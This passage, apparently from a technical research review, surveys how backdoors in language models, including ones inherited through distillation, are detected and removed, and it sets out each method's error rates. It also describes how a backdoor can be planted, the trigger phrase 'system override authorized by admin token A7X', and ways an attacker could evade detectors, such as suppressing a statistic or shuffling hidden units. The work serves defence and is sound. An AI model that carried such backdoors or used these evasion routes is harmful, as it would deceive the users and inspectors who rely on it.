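For four adapters, this gives 1 − 0.473, or about 53%. The bound holds even though Lelle set the threshold at the highest of the same four scores. More than a share p of clean adapters can exceed that score only if all four scored in the lowest 1 − p of clean adapters, which has a probability of at most (1 − p)⁴. A fifth clean adapter is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of the five, so it would exceed the threshold 20% of the time on average.

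| Clean models, none flagged | Source | Highest compatible false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Lelle, Llama 1B | 63% |
| 4 | Lelle, Qwen 1.5B | 53% |
| 6 | Khilar, after rescaling | 39% |
| 50 | Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, per model family | 5.8% |
| 299 | Number needed for a 1% bound | 1.0% |

Even a false alarm rate of 5.8% would be too high for a public hub. If 100 of 100,000 adapters had a backdoor and a detector caught all of them, it would also flag about 5,800 clean adapters. Fewer than 2% of the flagged adapters would then have a backdoor.

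The bounds also apply only to clean models like the ones tested. Lelle's four clean models all learned the same task with the same settings, while adapters on a hub differ in task, data, optimiser and training length.

### A classifier for one layer

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used many more adapters. For each of Qwen 2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, they calibrated on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, then tested on 50 new ones of each kind. They computed five numbers for each of the four attention projections in layer 21: the largest singular value, the Frobenius norm, concentration, entropy and kurtosis, which is high when a few entries of a matrix are much larger than the rest. A logistic regression combined the 20 numbers into one score and classified all 100 test adapters correctly for each model.

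No single statistic did as well, and the most informative one depended on the model. Averaged over the projections, it was kurtosis on Llama (AUC 0.979), concentration on Qwen (0.832) and entropy on Gemma (0.823). Within each family, poisoned adapters differed consistently from clean ones, but Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found no signature common to all three. Each new family therefore needs its own labelled collection of clean and poisoned adapters.

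The test was easier than a real inspection. The calibration and test adapters had the same two triggers, "cf" and "Important update:", and the clean test adapters came from datasets that the calibration set also covered, so only the training seeds were new. The perfect score shows that the classifier recognises known backdoors when they are retrained with new seeds, but its performance on unfamiliar backdoors remains unknown.

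This detector depends on location more than Lelle's does because it reads a single layer, the only one the adapters changed. If an inherited backdoor were in layer 12, the classifier would find no trace of it. An inspector would know which layer to calibrate on if the different training routes put backdoors in the same one, which is probably the clearest benefit of a shared location for weight-based detection.

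### Reading a trigger token from the weights

A flag doesn't identify the backdoor's trigger. Khilar's scan tries to find part of it by looking for tokens on which the early weight changes act unusually strongly compared with clean fine-tunes. It scores the attention and MLP inputs of each scanned layer separately, keeps each token's highest score and returns the top-ranked token made of at least three letters.

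The scan recovered a trigger token in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. Khilar counted recovering a near-synonym or a decoy as a failure. The eight SmolLM2 backdoors used triggers that Khilar created after fixing the whole procedure. Khilar had not applied the statistic to the GPT-2 triggers before, but had used them to help choose which layers to scan.

An inspector needs the base model and about six clean fine-tunes of it, which can be trained on a different task from the suspect model. The inspector doesn't have to run the suspect model, only the base model, once for each vocabulary token in each of five short contexts. This takes less than 15 minutes on one GPU for a vocabulary of 50,000.

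These models are small, with at most 0.5 billion parameters, and they learned one synthetic task with the trigger in 12.5% of the examples. The scan may not work on larger models, given Lelle's decline between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The output filter also excludes some triggers, such as the number 86465 in one of the distillation experiments. For the French rule, the scan could at best return one female name, and the inspector would have to guess that other names work too.

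An attacker who knows the statistic can suppress it, so a scan that finds nothing doesn't prove that a model is clean. Khilar also cites proofs that, in some kinds of network, someone who sets the weights directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient inspection. Those proofs don't cover backdoors that a model learns from data, and both routes here produce backdoors that way.

### A signature of training, not of behaviour

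Lelle's statistic also flags adapters whose backdoor doesn't work. Three Qwen 1.5B adapters trained on 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples scored 1.060, 1.101 and 1.113 × 10⁻⁴, all above the threshold. At those poison counts, the attack succeeded at most 1.7% of the time, no more often than in a clean adapter. The adapter trained on 10 examples scored higher than the average for 20 examples, where the attack usually worked. In one of Khilar's Qwen models, the scan still ranked a trigger token first after later training had destroyed the backdoor.

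These models can have the signature without the behaviour, but they had trained on the trigger, and the signature may be a trace of that training. The result may therefore not extend to weak students trained on numbers, which have some of the behaviour but have never seen the trigger. A weight change responds mainly to the inputs that occurred in training, so Khilar's scan, which looks for weights that respond to a trigger token, is particularly likely to miss an inherited backdoor.

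A weak backdoor is also hard to detect by norm, even when the norm is measured in exactly the right modules. The French students' margin gaps were about 30% of their teachers'. If the backdoor's part of the weight change shrinks in the same proportion and is at right angles to the rest, its effect on the norm depends on its square and falls to about 9% of the effect in the teachers.

Poisoning shifted Lelle's statistic on Qwen 1.5B by 4.2 standard deviations of the clean scores, and 9% of that shift is about 0.4. A shift of 0.4 would give an AUC of about 0.6 if the clean and poisoned scores were normally distributed with equal spread. On Qwen 7B, the shift at full strength was 0.26 standard deviations, and the detector failed.

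An inspector could preserve more of the signal by measuring directions. If the inspector knows the direction that a direct backdoor adds to a module, projecting a student's change onto that direction gives 30% of the original value instead of 9%. This works only if both training routes change the same directions, which is a stronger condition than changing the same modules.

The clean reference must also match the student's training. Lelle's clean adapters were trained for 200 steps, whereas the French students were trained for about 45,000 updates. A threshold calibrated on the adapters might flag every number-trained student, with or without a backdoor. The detection rate would then look perfect unless the test also included students of clean teachers.

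### Detectors that run the model

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner developed at Microsoft that needs only the suspect model. It requires no clean reference and no knowledge of the trigger or the response. It exploits the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned examples:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, often with text from its training data. It repeats this with 510 sampling settings.
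2. It groups the outputs and extracts strings that recur in them.
3. It cuts these strings into candidate triggers and adds each one to ordinary prompts.
4. It scores the candidates by three signs of an active backdoor. The prompt's tokens give little attention to the trigger, the output becomes more predictable, and the output differs strongly from the one without the trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues checked the memorisation on 12 Phi-4-mini models, trained with three seeds for each of four methods: full fine-tuning, LoRA, LoRA on a base model compressed to 8 bits, and LoRA on one compressed to 4 bits. The models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. Khilar says a scanner of this design detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms, but doesn't give the number of clean models, so the false alarm rate can't be bounded as above.

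The scanner doesn't have to find the whole trigger. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

The scanner's success with four fine-tuning methods may not carry over to other training routes, because all four trained on text that contained the trigger, which the models could memorise. A student trained on numbers would probably reproduce number sequences, leaving the scanner's later steps without a useful candidate trigger. An inspector could supply candidates instead, such as a list of first names. Even then, the attention pattern might be weak for the French rule, because the answer still depends on the rest of the prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw a weaker attention pattern in a backdoor for writing insecure code than in one that always produced the same sentence.

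Lelle's other detector tests behaviour. It puts about 20 prefixes before known prompt injections and records how often each prefix gets them labelled benign. The score is the highest rate minus the average rate. When the prefixes included other RFC references but not the trigger itself, a threshold of 0.025 caught all 30 poisoned adapters. The same threshold correctly classified every adapter tested on Qwen 7B and Llama. It transferred much better than the weight statistics, though only a few adapters were tested on those models.

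Its weakness is that it depends on the choice of prefixes. Without RFC references, it caught 25 of the 30. Lelle also trained adapters with the trigger "system override authorized by admin token A7X" and tested them with prefixes that didn't resemble the trigger. The three poisoned adapters scored 0.019 to 0.031, and a clean one scored 0.029, which exceeded the threshold and would have been a false alarm.

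How a model acquired its backdoor matters less for this kind of test. The French students answered in French only when a prompt had a female name, so an inspector who thought to try names and look for French would have spotted them easily.

### A classifier for triggered prompts

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small classifier on the activity of ten sparse autoencoder features. They chose the features from a single backdoor, which makes a model comply with harmful requests. They report that the classifier also worked on other backdoors and other models without retraining, and did better than classifiers based on the residual stream or the weight changes.

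The classifier predicts from a model's activations whether a prompt contains a trigger, rather than whether the model has a backdoor. It is therefore best suited to monitoring a model in use, when an attacker may supply the trigger. An inspector who doesn't know the trigger has no triggered prompts to test with it.

The classifier can work on a student model only if the inherited backdoor activates the same features as the direct one, whether or not the two use the same modules. It may not activate them, since steering those features worked less well on the backdoor inserted by weight editing.

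### Auditing with the weights and a known target

In the most varied test, described in a forum post, Hughes, Xing and colleagues backdoored a few hundred models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used supervised fine-tuning and varied the trigger, its position, the target behaviour and the share of poisoned data. The inspector had the weights and knew which behaviour to look for, such as complying with harmful requests, but had no training data.

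Finding the trigger was still difficult. Two methods that optimise a prompt to produce the behaviour found general jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. A third method used second derivatives to estimate how much each token changes the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusal. It recovered the trigger 42% of the time. Testing thousands of vocabulary tokens one by one often found single-token triggers, but many other tokens also made the models comply.

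It was easier to notice that something was wrong. The backdoored models' accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, differed from that of clean fine-tunes by −7.5 to +10 points, so the poisoning had also changed their behaviour on ordinary prompts. A well-hidden backdoor, or a faint copy of one in a student model, might not be detectable this way.

Hughes and colleagues argue that an inspector has to know the attacker's objective, because every model has countless harmless triggers. The instruction "Respond Spanish:" switches the output language much as a female name does under the French rule, and the two can be told apart only by their purpose. The Microsoft scanner doesn't need to know the objective because it searches the memorised poisoned examples. A student trained on numbers has no such examples, so the argument from Hughes and colleagues applies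 more strongly to inherited backdoors.

### The missing test on students

None of these studies tested its detector on a student that acquired a backdoor by distillation, so their accuracy on such students is unknown.

A suitable test would calibrate each detector on direct backdoors and apply it, without adjustment, to students of backdoored teachers and students of clean teachers. The AUC between the two groups would show whether the detector responds to the inherited backdoor or just to number training. Plotting each student's score against its margin gap would show how strong a backdoor has to be for the detector to flag it. Bounding the false-alarm rate below 5% would take 59 students of clean teachers, even if the detector raised no false alarms. Each student takes 45,000 updates to train, so a first study would probably have to accept a looser bound.

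### What an inspector can do now

The inspector's options depend mainly on which other models are available.

An inspector who has the base model and clean fine-tunes can compute weight changes, calibrate a threshold for the suspect adapter's base model and LoRA rank, and run Khilar's token scan. The inspector can then put any token the scan returns into test prompts in an isolated environment. Combining weight and behavioural tests also helps. On Qwen 1.5B, when the prefixes contained no RFC references, one or both versions of Lelle's prefix test missed six adapters, and the weight statistic caught all six.

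If a defender has the base model but no clean fine-tunes, training some is worthwhile. Lelle's clean adapters needed only 200 steps on 546 examples, and Khilar's scan can use clean models trained on an unrelated task. A handful is enough for a comparison, though too few to estimate the false alarm rate reliably.

An inspector without the base model can still read the weight change from a LoRA adapter, because the file contains the matrices A and B. If the adapter has been merged into the full model, the inspector can't recover the change or use the weight-based detectors. The Microsoft scanner and behavioural tests still work on a merged model, though the scanner needs memorised examples.

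If a model may have inherited a backdoor, it is often best to check its teacher, where the behaviour may be much stronger, as it was in the French experiment. If the teacher was trained directly, it is also the kind of model researchers have tested these detectors on. But the teacher may be unavailable, or it may itself have inherited the backdoor.

An inspector who has only the student can take pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as a name, a date or a country, and compare the probability of the suspected response after each prompt. This comparison can reveal the French rule even in a student that never writes French.

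## What a shared location would do for removal

An inspector who has flagged a student model can discard it or try to repair it. Repair would be easier if the same edit removed the backdoor whichever training route produced it. The inspector could then plant the French rule in a copy of the base model, find an edit that removes it, and apply that edit to a student whose own backdoor is too weak to study.

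### Why the same edit might not work

The reasoning behind a common cure is short:

1. The direct backdoor and the inherited one both depend on what fine-tuning changed in a set of modules, M.
2. A certain edit to M stops the direct backdoor.
3. So the same edit stops the inherited one.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the edit may act on something in M that only the direct model has. How much this matters depends on the edit. A weight reset discards all the changes that fine-tuning made to M, whatever their direction, so it will also stop the student's backdoor if that backdoor depends on changes there. It will also discard anything useful that the student learned in those modules.

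A narrower edit does less damage, but it only works on both models if they share more than a location. Suppose the direct backdoor writes to the residual stream along a direction u of length one, and the edit deletes that direction from a down projection's weight change:

ΔW_edited = ΔW − uuᵀΔW

If the student's backdoor writes along a direction whose cosine with u is c, the edit leaves a fraction √(1 − c²) of its signal in place. That fraction is 95% for c = 0.3 and 44% for c = 0.9, although a cosine of 0.9 would count as excellent agreement in a comparison of weight changes.

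Removal also depends on the strength of the signal. If a direct model adds a signal s to the residual stream and a weaker student adds only 0.3s, an edit that subtracts s leaves none of the signal in the direct model and −0.7s in the student. The effect of −0.7s is hard to predict. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. He also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards their own task but steer towards an unrelated one when added together. Deleting the component along s, instead of subtracting a fixed amount, avoids the overshoot.

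The student may also have a copy of the rule outside M as a backup. Khilar's weight resets showed that direct backdoors can have backups, and a student's backups may be in different modules from its teacher's. Distillation could even make backups more common, because it changes every module that affects the number outputs.

Finally, M may also contribute to ordinary behaviour. The late MLPs that produce French for Maria probably also produce it for a user who asks for French. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared the neurons of fine-tuned models, including some with backdoors and some trained by subliminal learning, with those of their base versions. They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that the neurons already had after pretraining. If this is typical of backdoors, few modules will contribute only to the backdoor, and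 an edit strong enough to remove it will usually damage some ordinary behaviour.

### A cross-removal test

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether an edit made for a directly trained model works on a distilled student. Such a test is simple to describe. The researchers build the edit on some of the direct models, confirm it on direct models with other seeds, and fix it completely, including its strength, before applying it to any student. They then need three comparisons:

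- *A random edit of equal size.* It should have the same rank and norm in each module as the real one. A weak backdoor may disappear after almost any disturbance.
- *The same edit in clean models.* Clean fine-tunes and students of clean teachers show what the edit costs a model that has no backdoor to remove.
- *An edit made for the student itself.* Using the same method and the same limit on size, this shows how much removal was possible.

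With g as the student's margin gap after each edit, the transferred edit's share of the possible removal is

(g_random − g_transferred) / (g_random − g_own)

Suppose the gap is 12 before any edit, 11 after the random edit, 5 after the transferred edit and 1 after the student's own edit. The share is then (11 − 5)/(11 − 1) = 0.6.

The researchers should measure triggered behaviour with names that were not used to build the edit, and report both the margin gap and the rate of French answers. They should also measure accuracy on ordinary tasks and check that the model still writes French on request. They should read its free-form answers too, because multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that an intervention does to written answers. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues) reports this problem in steered backdoored models.

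| Transferred edit in the student | Other results | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the rule | The random edit doesn't, and ordinary behaviour is intact | The edit acts on something both models share |
| Removes the rule | The random edit does too | The student's backdoor is fragile, which says little about sharing |
| Removes the rule | Written answers get worse in clean models too | The edit damages functions that ordinary answers need |
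| Fails | The student's own edit to the same modules works | Same modules, but different directions or strengths |
| Fails | Only an edit to other or additional modules works | A different location, or a spare copy |

Tests on students trained only on numbers understate how much useful ability removal could destroy. These students have learned nothing useful, so resetting all their weights loses only their skill at continuing number sequences. A realistic test needs students that also learned a useful ability from the same teacher.

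The choice of direct model that the edit comes from also matters, because an inspector will rarely have the student's own teacher. An edit that works only if it comes from that teacher would be scientifically interesting but have little practical use.

### Removing an unknown backdoor by planting known ones

In 2024, *Sleeper Agents* reported that safety training can leave a backdoor in place. Later results show that fine-tuning on clean data sometimes removes a backdoor, but this depends on the model and the trigger, so a defender can't count on it. *Backdoor Collapse* reused one of the *Sleeper Agents* triggers, "Current year: 2024", and trained models to begin their answers with "Aha" when they saw it. Further fine-tuning on clean data left attack success at 100% on Llama-3-8B and 85% on Qwen2.5-7B, but reduced it to 23% on Mistral-7B. With a single-word trigger, attack success fell to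 1.6% on Mistral and stayed near 80% or above on the other two. When the trigger was a passage of verse, at least 92% of attacks still worked on every model.

The paper's own method, Locphylax, is the nearest thing to a common cure. It needs no knowledge of the attacker's trigger or response:

1. The defender plants two backdoors in the suspect model, with triggers such as "Make life better". Both make the model write "What can I say". An extra training term pulls the last-layer activations for the two triggers together.
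2. After this, the attacker's trigger tends to produce "What can I say" as well.
3. The defender retrains the model to give correct answers to prompts with the planted triggers, along with ordinary clean examples.

The table gives the attack success rates that remained after each defence, averaged over the three triggers.

| Defence | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | 41.5% | 90.3% | 89.6% |
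| Distillation from a cleaned copy | 60.1% | 55.3% | 89.3% |
| Mixing in pretrained weights (Fine-Mixing) | 18.7% | 27.5% | 9.4% |
| Planting and removing known backdoors | 5.9% | 2.9% | 4.4% |

Fine-Mixing partially resets a model by replacing some of its weights with pretrained ones, then fine-tunes it on clean data. It removed backdoors fairly well without using any information about where they were, which suggests that resetting the modules that contain the backdoor might work better.

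Planting also worked on backdoors installed directly, whether by supervised fine-tuning, RLHF or BadEdit's weight edits. When the trigger was inserted text, fewer than 10% of attacks succeeded afterwards. The researchers did not test it on distilled student models.

The measurements suggest that planting creates the overlap, so this success may not show that different backdoors already share a location. In the Qwen model, the attacker's backdoor originally depended most on attention heads in layer 18. After planting, it depended most on layer 4, which the planted backdoors used. The change was just as clear in the RLHF model. The researchers disabled attention heads one at a time, by making each spread its attention evenly, and averaged the fall in attack success over each layer. Layers 5 and 11 mattered most at first, with an average fall of 97% in both. After planting, the average fall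 was only about 20% in those two layers, while in layers 4, 6 and 7 it rose from less than 30% to between 85 and 96%.

This suggests that a method that moves a backdoor before removing it might work on inherited backdoors even if the two routes use different modules. But an inspector who located the original backdoor and edited layer 18 after planting would be editing the wrong layer.

The French rule could still survive removal. In the last layer, prompts with the attacker's trigger lay outside the cluster of normal prompts, so the model may have learned to answer any unusual prompt with "What can I say". A female name doesn't make a prompt unusual. When the trigger was a sentence structure instead of inserted words, 23% of attacks on Llama-3 still worked after removal, which fits this explanation.

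The evidence that Locphylax does no harm is also limited. Accuracy on sentiment classification changed by no more than about half a percentage point, and the test of general ability was MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. Neither test would reveal much of any damage to longer written answers.

### Blocking shared features during training

Mahmoud and colleagues used the five features they had found in several backdoors to stop new ones from forming. Their method, concept-ablation fine-tuning, suppresses the features' directions in the model's activations while it trains on the poisoned data. If D holds the five directions as columns, one can write the ablation as

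h′ = h − D(DᵀD)⁻¹Dᵀh

where h is the activation and h′ has no component along any of the five. Training then gains nothing from a solution that depends on those directions at that point in the network, and has to find another one or fail to learn the backdoor.

On Qwen3-8B, attack success after ordinary fine-tuning and after ablation was:

- 95.0% and 3.0% for complying with harmful requests
- 100% and 0% for writing a threatening sentence
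- 89.0% and 2.0% for harmful advice when the prompt names a particular country
- 100% and 8.6% for misclassifying sentiment

The country and sentiment results are the most informative, because neither backdoor was used to choose the features. But on Gemma-3-4B, the method reduced the country backdoor only from 32.3% to 29.2%, and refusal backdoors were generally harder to suppress. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the refusal results to overlap with ordinary safety behaviour. The same difficulty would arise in removing a module M that the model also depends on for other work. Ablating five random features would show how much of the benefit comes from these particular ones.

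This method is preventive, so it doesn't help with a downloaded model that already has a backdoor. It suits the indirect route well because a student's developer controls the student's training even when someone else supplied the teacher. For the French rule, the developer could ablate a feature for French while the student trains on numbers. Number sequences don't require French, so the ablation should do little harm to the student's performance on them. But the developer would have to suspect in advance that the rule involved French, and the student might still learn it through later layers. Nobody seems to have tried concept ablation during number distillation.

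### Methods for which a shared location is unnecessary or harmful

Module switching starts from the opposite assumption. In *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching*, Li, Arora and colleagues (2025) argue that different backdoored models rarely have their backdoors in the same place. A defender can then combine modules from two or more suspect models into one, so that each backdoor loses some of the parts it needs.

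They analyse a linear network with two layers, W₁ and W₂. Leaving out a small interaction term, the backdoor in a hybrid that takes its first layer from model i and its second from model j is

B_ij = W₂ΔW₁ⁱ + ΔW₂ʲW₁

Suppose a teacher and a student both have the French rule with strength 1, the teacher entirely in the first layer and the student entirely in the second. A hybrid with the teacher's first layer and the student's second has strength 2, and the reverse hybrid has strength 0. If both models have the rule in the first layer, each hybrid has strength 1, so switching layers doesn't weaken the rule. A shared location would therefore make this defence less effective for a teacher and its student, while helping almost every other method discussed here.

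Li and colleagues prove that, on average, the outputs of switched models are at least as far from the original backdoored models' outputs as a weight-averaged model's outputs are. But in the same example, the hybrids with strengths 2 and 0 are equally far from the originals, so a defender can't tell from distance alone whether the backdoor has been doubled or removed. To choose between hybrids, Li and colleagues compare their internal representations on 20 to 50 clean examples per class.

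For deep networks, an evolutionary search chooses which model supplies each module. It penalises taking neighbouring modules from the same model, including neighbours linked through the residual stream, and rewards variety across layers. The search uses only the architecture, so the researchers can reuse a plan made for one model, such as RoBERTa, on another with the same structure. They report better protection than weight averaging, which typically needs three to six related models, even when some of the models share a backdoor. That case is relevant to a teacher and its students, but the experiments concern backdoors from poisoned data, not distillation.

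*Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) removes backdoors from image models without locating them. Its two-stage method relies on the fact that shuffling the hidden units in a layer doesn't change the network's outputs if the next layer's inputs are rearranged to match.

In the first, they copy the backdoored model and shuffle the copy's units so that its internal features differ as much as possible from the original's. They then train a curved path between the two sets of weights, using only clean data:

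θ(t) = (1 − t)²θ_original + 2t(1 − t)θ_bend + t²θ_shuffled

Only θ_bend changes during this training. At the middle of the path, where t = 0.5, the weights are one quarter original, one half θ_bend and one quarter shuffled copy. Training on clean data preserves ordinary behaviour there, but nothing in that data maintains the backdoor. The second stage aligns the original model's units with those of a model taken from the middle of the path, then trains another path between the two to recover lost accuracy.

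Peng and colleagues report results comparable to the best existing methods on three image datasets, and also apply the method to image encoders trained without labels. Their proof shows only that the *upper bound* on the loss for triggered images rises. This allows a higher loss but doesn't guarantee one, so the evidence that the method removes backdoors comes from the experiments.

For a language-model student, the clean data should not come from the old teacher. The method normally reuses the original training procedure, which for a student is distillation, and distilling from the old teacher could teach it the backdoor again.

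The symmetry also complicates edits based on location. Someone could shuffle the hidden units in a backdoored model's MLPs before publishing it. The model would behave exactly as before, but W − W₀ would no longer measure what training changed, and resetting a single matrix to its base values would break the MLP. An inspector would first have to match the units to those of the base model. The shuffle would not affect directions in the residual stream, so an edit to what the down projection writes would still apply.

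### One direction for many models

Steering would be the easiest shared fix, because a defender could add the same direction to every suspect model's activations without changing the weights. In November 2026, Harabor and colleagues tried this on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They built a general direction from six questions in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, an Anthropic post. It worked no better than random directions, and no single steering vector disabled the backdoors across a whole model family without breaking the models.

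A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't normally know the trigger. Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar difference in Qwen3-8B. They took the average difference between triggered and clean activations from a single backdoor and used it to steer models with other backdoors. This reduced attack success by 77% for the refusal backdoor and 39% for the country backdoor, but by less than 2% for either sentiment backdoor. A general direction for misaligned behaviour reduced it less, by 4% for refusal and 38% for country.

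The trigger-based experiment is close to a cross-removal test, except that all its backdoors came from direct methods. Its results are evidence against a universal direction. Two backdoors with similar behaviour might still share a direction, so one found from a planted French rule could help remove an inherited French rule, even if it didn't help remove a refusal backdoor.

Zhong, Xu and Naseem (2026), in *Activation Decomposition and Steering for LLM Backdoor Remediation*, report better results from steering, which they found effective against several attacks. They compare the activations for pairs of prompts that contain the same harmless meaning in different proportions, and derive the steering direction from the difference. Their result is compatible with the failures in the 16 models, because a direction fitted to particular prompts can work even when one fixed adjustment for a whole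 model family fails.

### Removing the response or the recognition

An edit can stop the French rule by preventing the model from writing French or from recognising the name. Either edit leaves the other part of the backdoor in place.

If the edit removes only the response, the model may still detect female names and send the signal onwards. Attack success would be zero, but later fine-tuning might reconnect the signal to French or to something else. If the edit removes only the recognition, another trigger could still activate the response. Qin, Hua and colleagues showed that the response can occur without the recognition. Using only prompts without the trigger, they trained steering vectors that made models perform a backdoored action. They could infer the trigger from those vectors in models with toy backdoors, but not in models with more realistic ones.

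A leftover ability to write French is harmless, and the base model had it anyway, but a leftover disposition to give harmful advice could do harm. Tests can also miss that recognition was only partly removed, for instance if the edit covers Maria and Anna but not a name the inspector never tried.

Theory suggests that the two training routes are more likely to share the modules that produce the response than those that recognise the trigger. An edit to the response modules is therefore more likely to transfer from a direct model to a student than an edit to the trigger modules. But it is also more likely to damage ordinary French, and it leaves the student's name detector in place.

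Research on unlearning, which tries to delete hazardous knowledge from a model, shows that suppression can easily be mistaken for removal. Shone and Dunlap examined 23 public models that had been trained to unlearn cybersecurity knowledge. The models' accuracy on a standard multiple-choice test had dropped towards chance. But according to a news report, Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026), 14 of them still assigned the highest probability to the text of the correct answer on most questions the original model had answered correctly.

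The methods that scored best on the standard test created something like a backdoor. Certain neurons responded 20 to 100 times more strongly to cybersecurity text than before, and the resulting noise disrupted the answer. In some models, restoring a small group of altered neurons brought the answers back, while restoring random neurons had almost no effect. With other methods, the model still seemed to compute the answer in its middle layers but then suppress it near the end.

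A repaired French model can be checked in similar ways. If French answers return when its early half is joined to the unrepaired model's late half, the early half still recognises names. The reverse pairing tests whether the repaired late half can still produce the French response. Researchers could also retrain the repaired model on a few triggered examples and count how many it needs to relearn the rule. If it needs far fewer than a clean fine-tuned model does, the edit probably left part of the backdoor behind.

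These checks require a known trigger. Without one, the inspector has to rely on general detection methods. In the benchmark from *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, some methods could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself. A repaired model that passes such tests may still have its backdoor.

When the base model is available, training a new student with a different teacher avoids the problem. Keeping the old teacher and filtering its data is riskier. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, in *GhostBusters*, point to experiments in which distillation passed on a teacher's unwanted traits even after researchers removed the documents that obviously displayed them. If the data were number sequences, researchers would find no obvious examples to remove.
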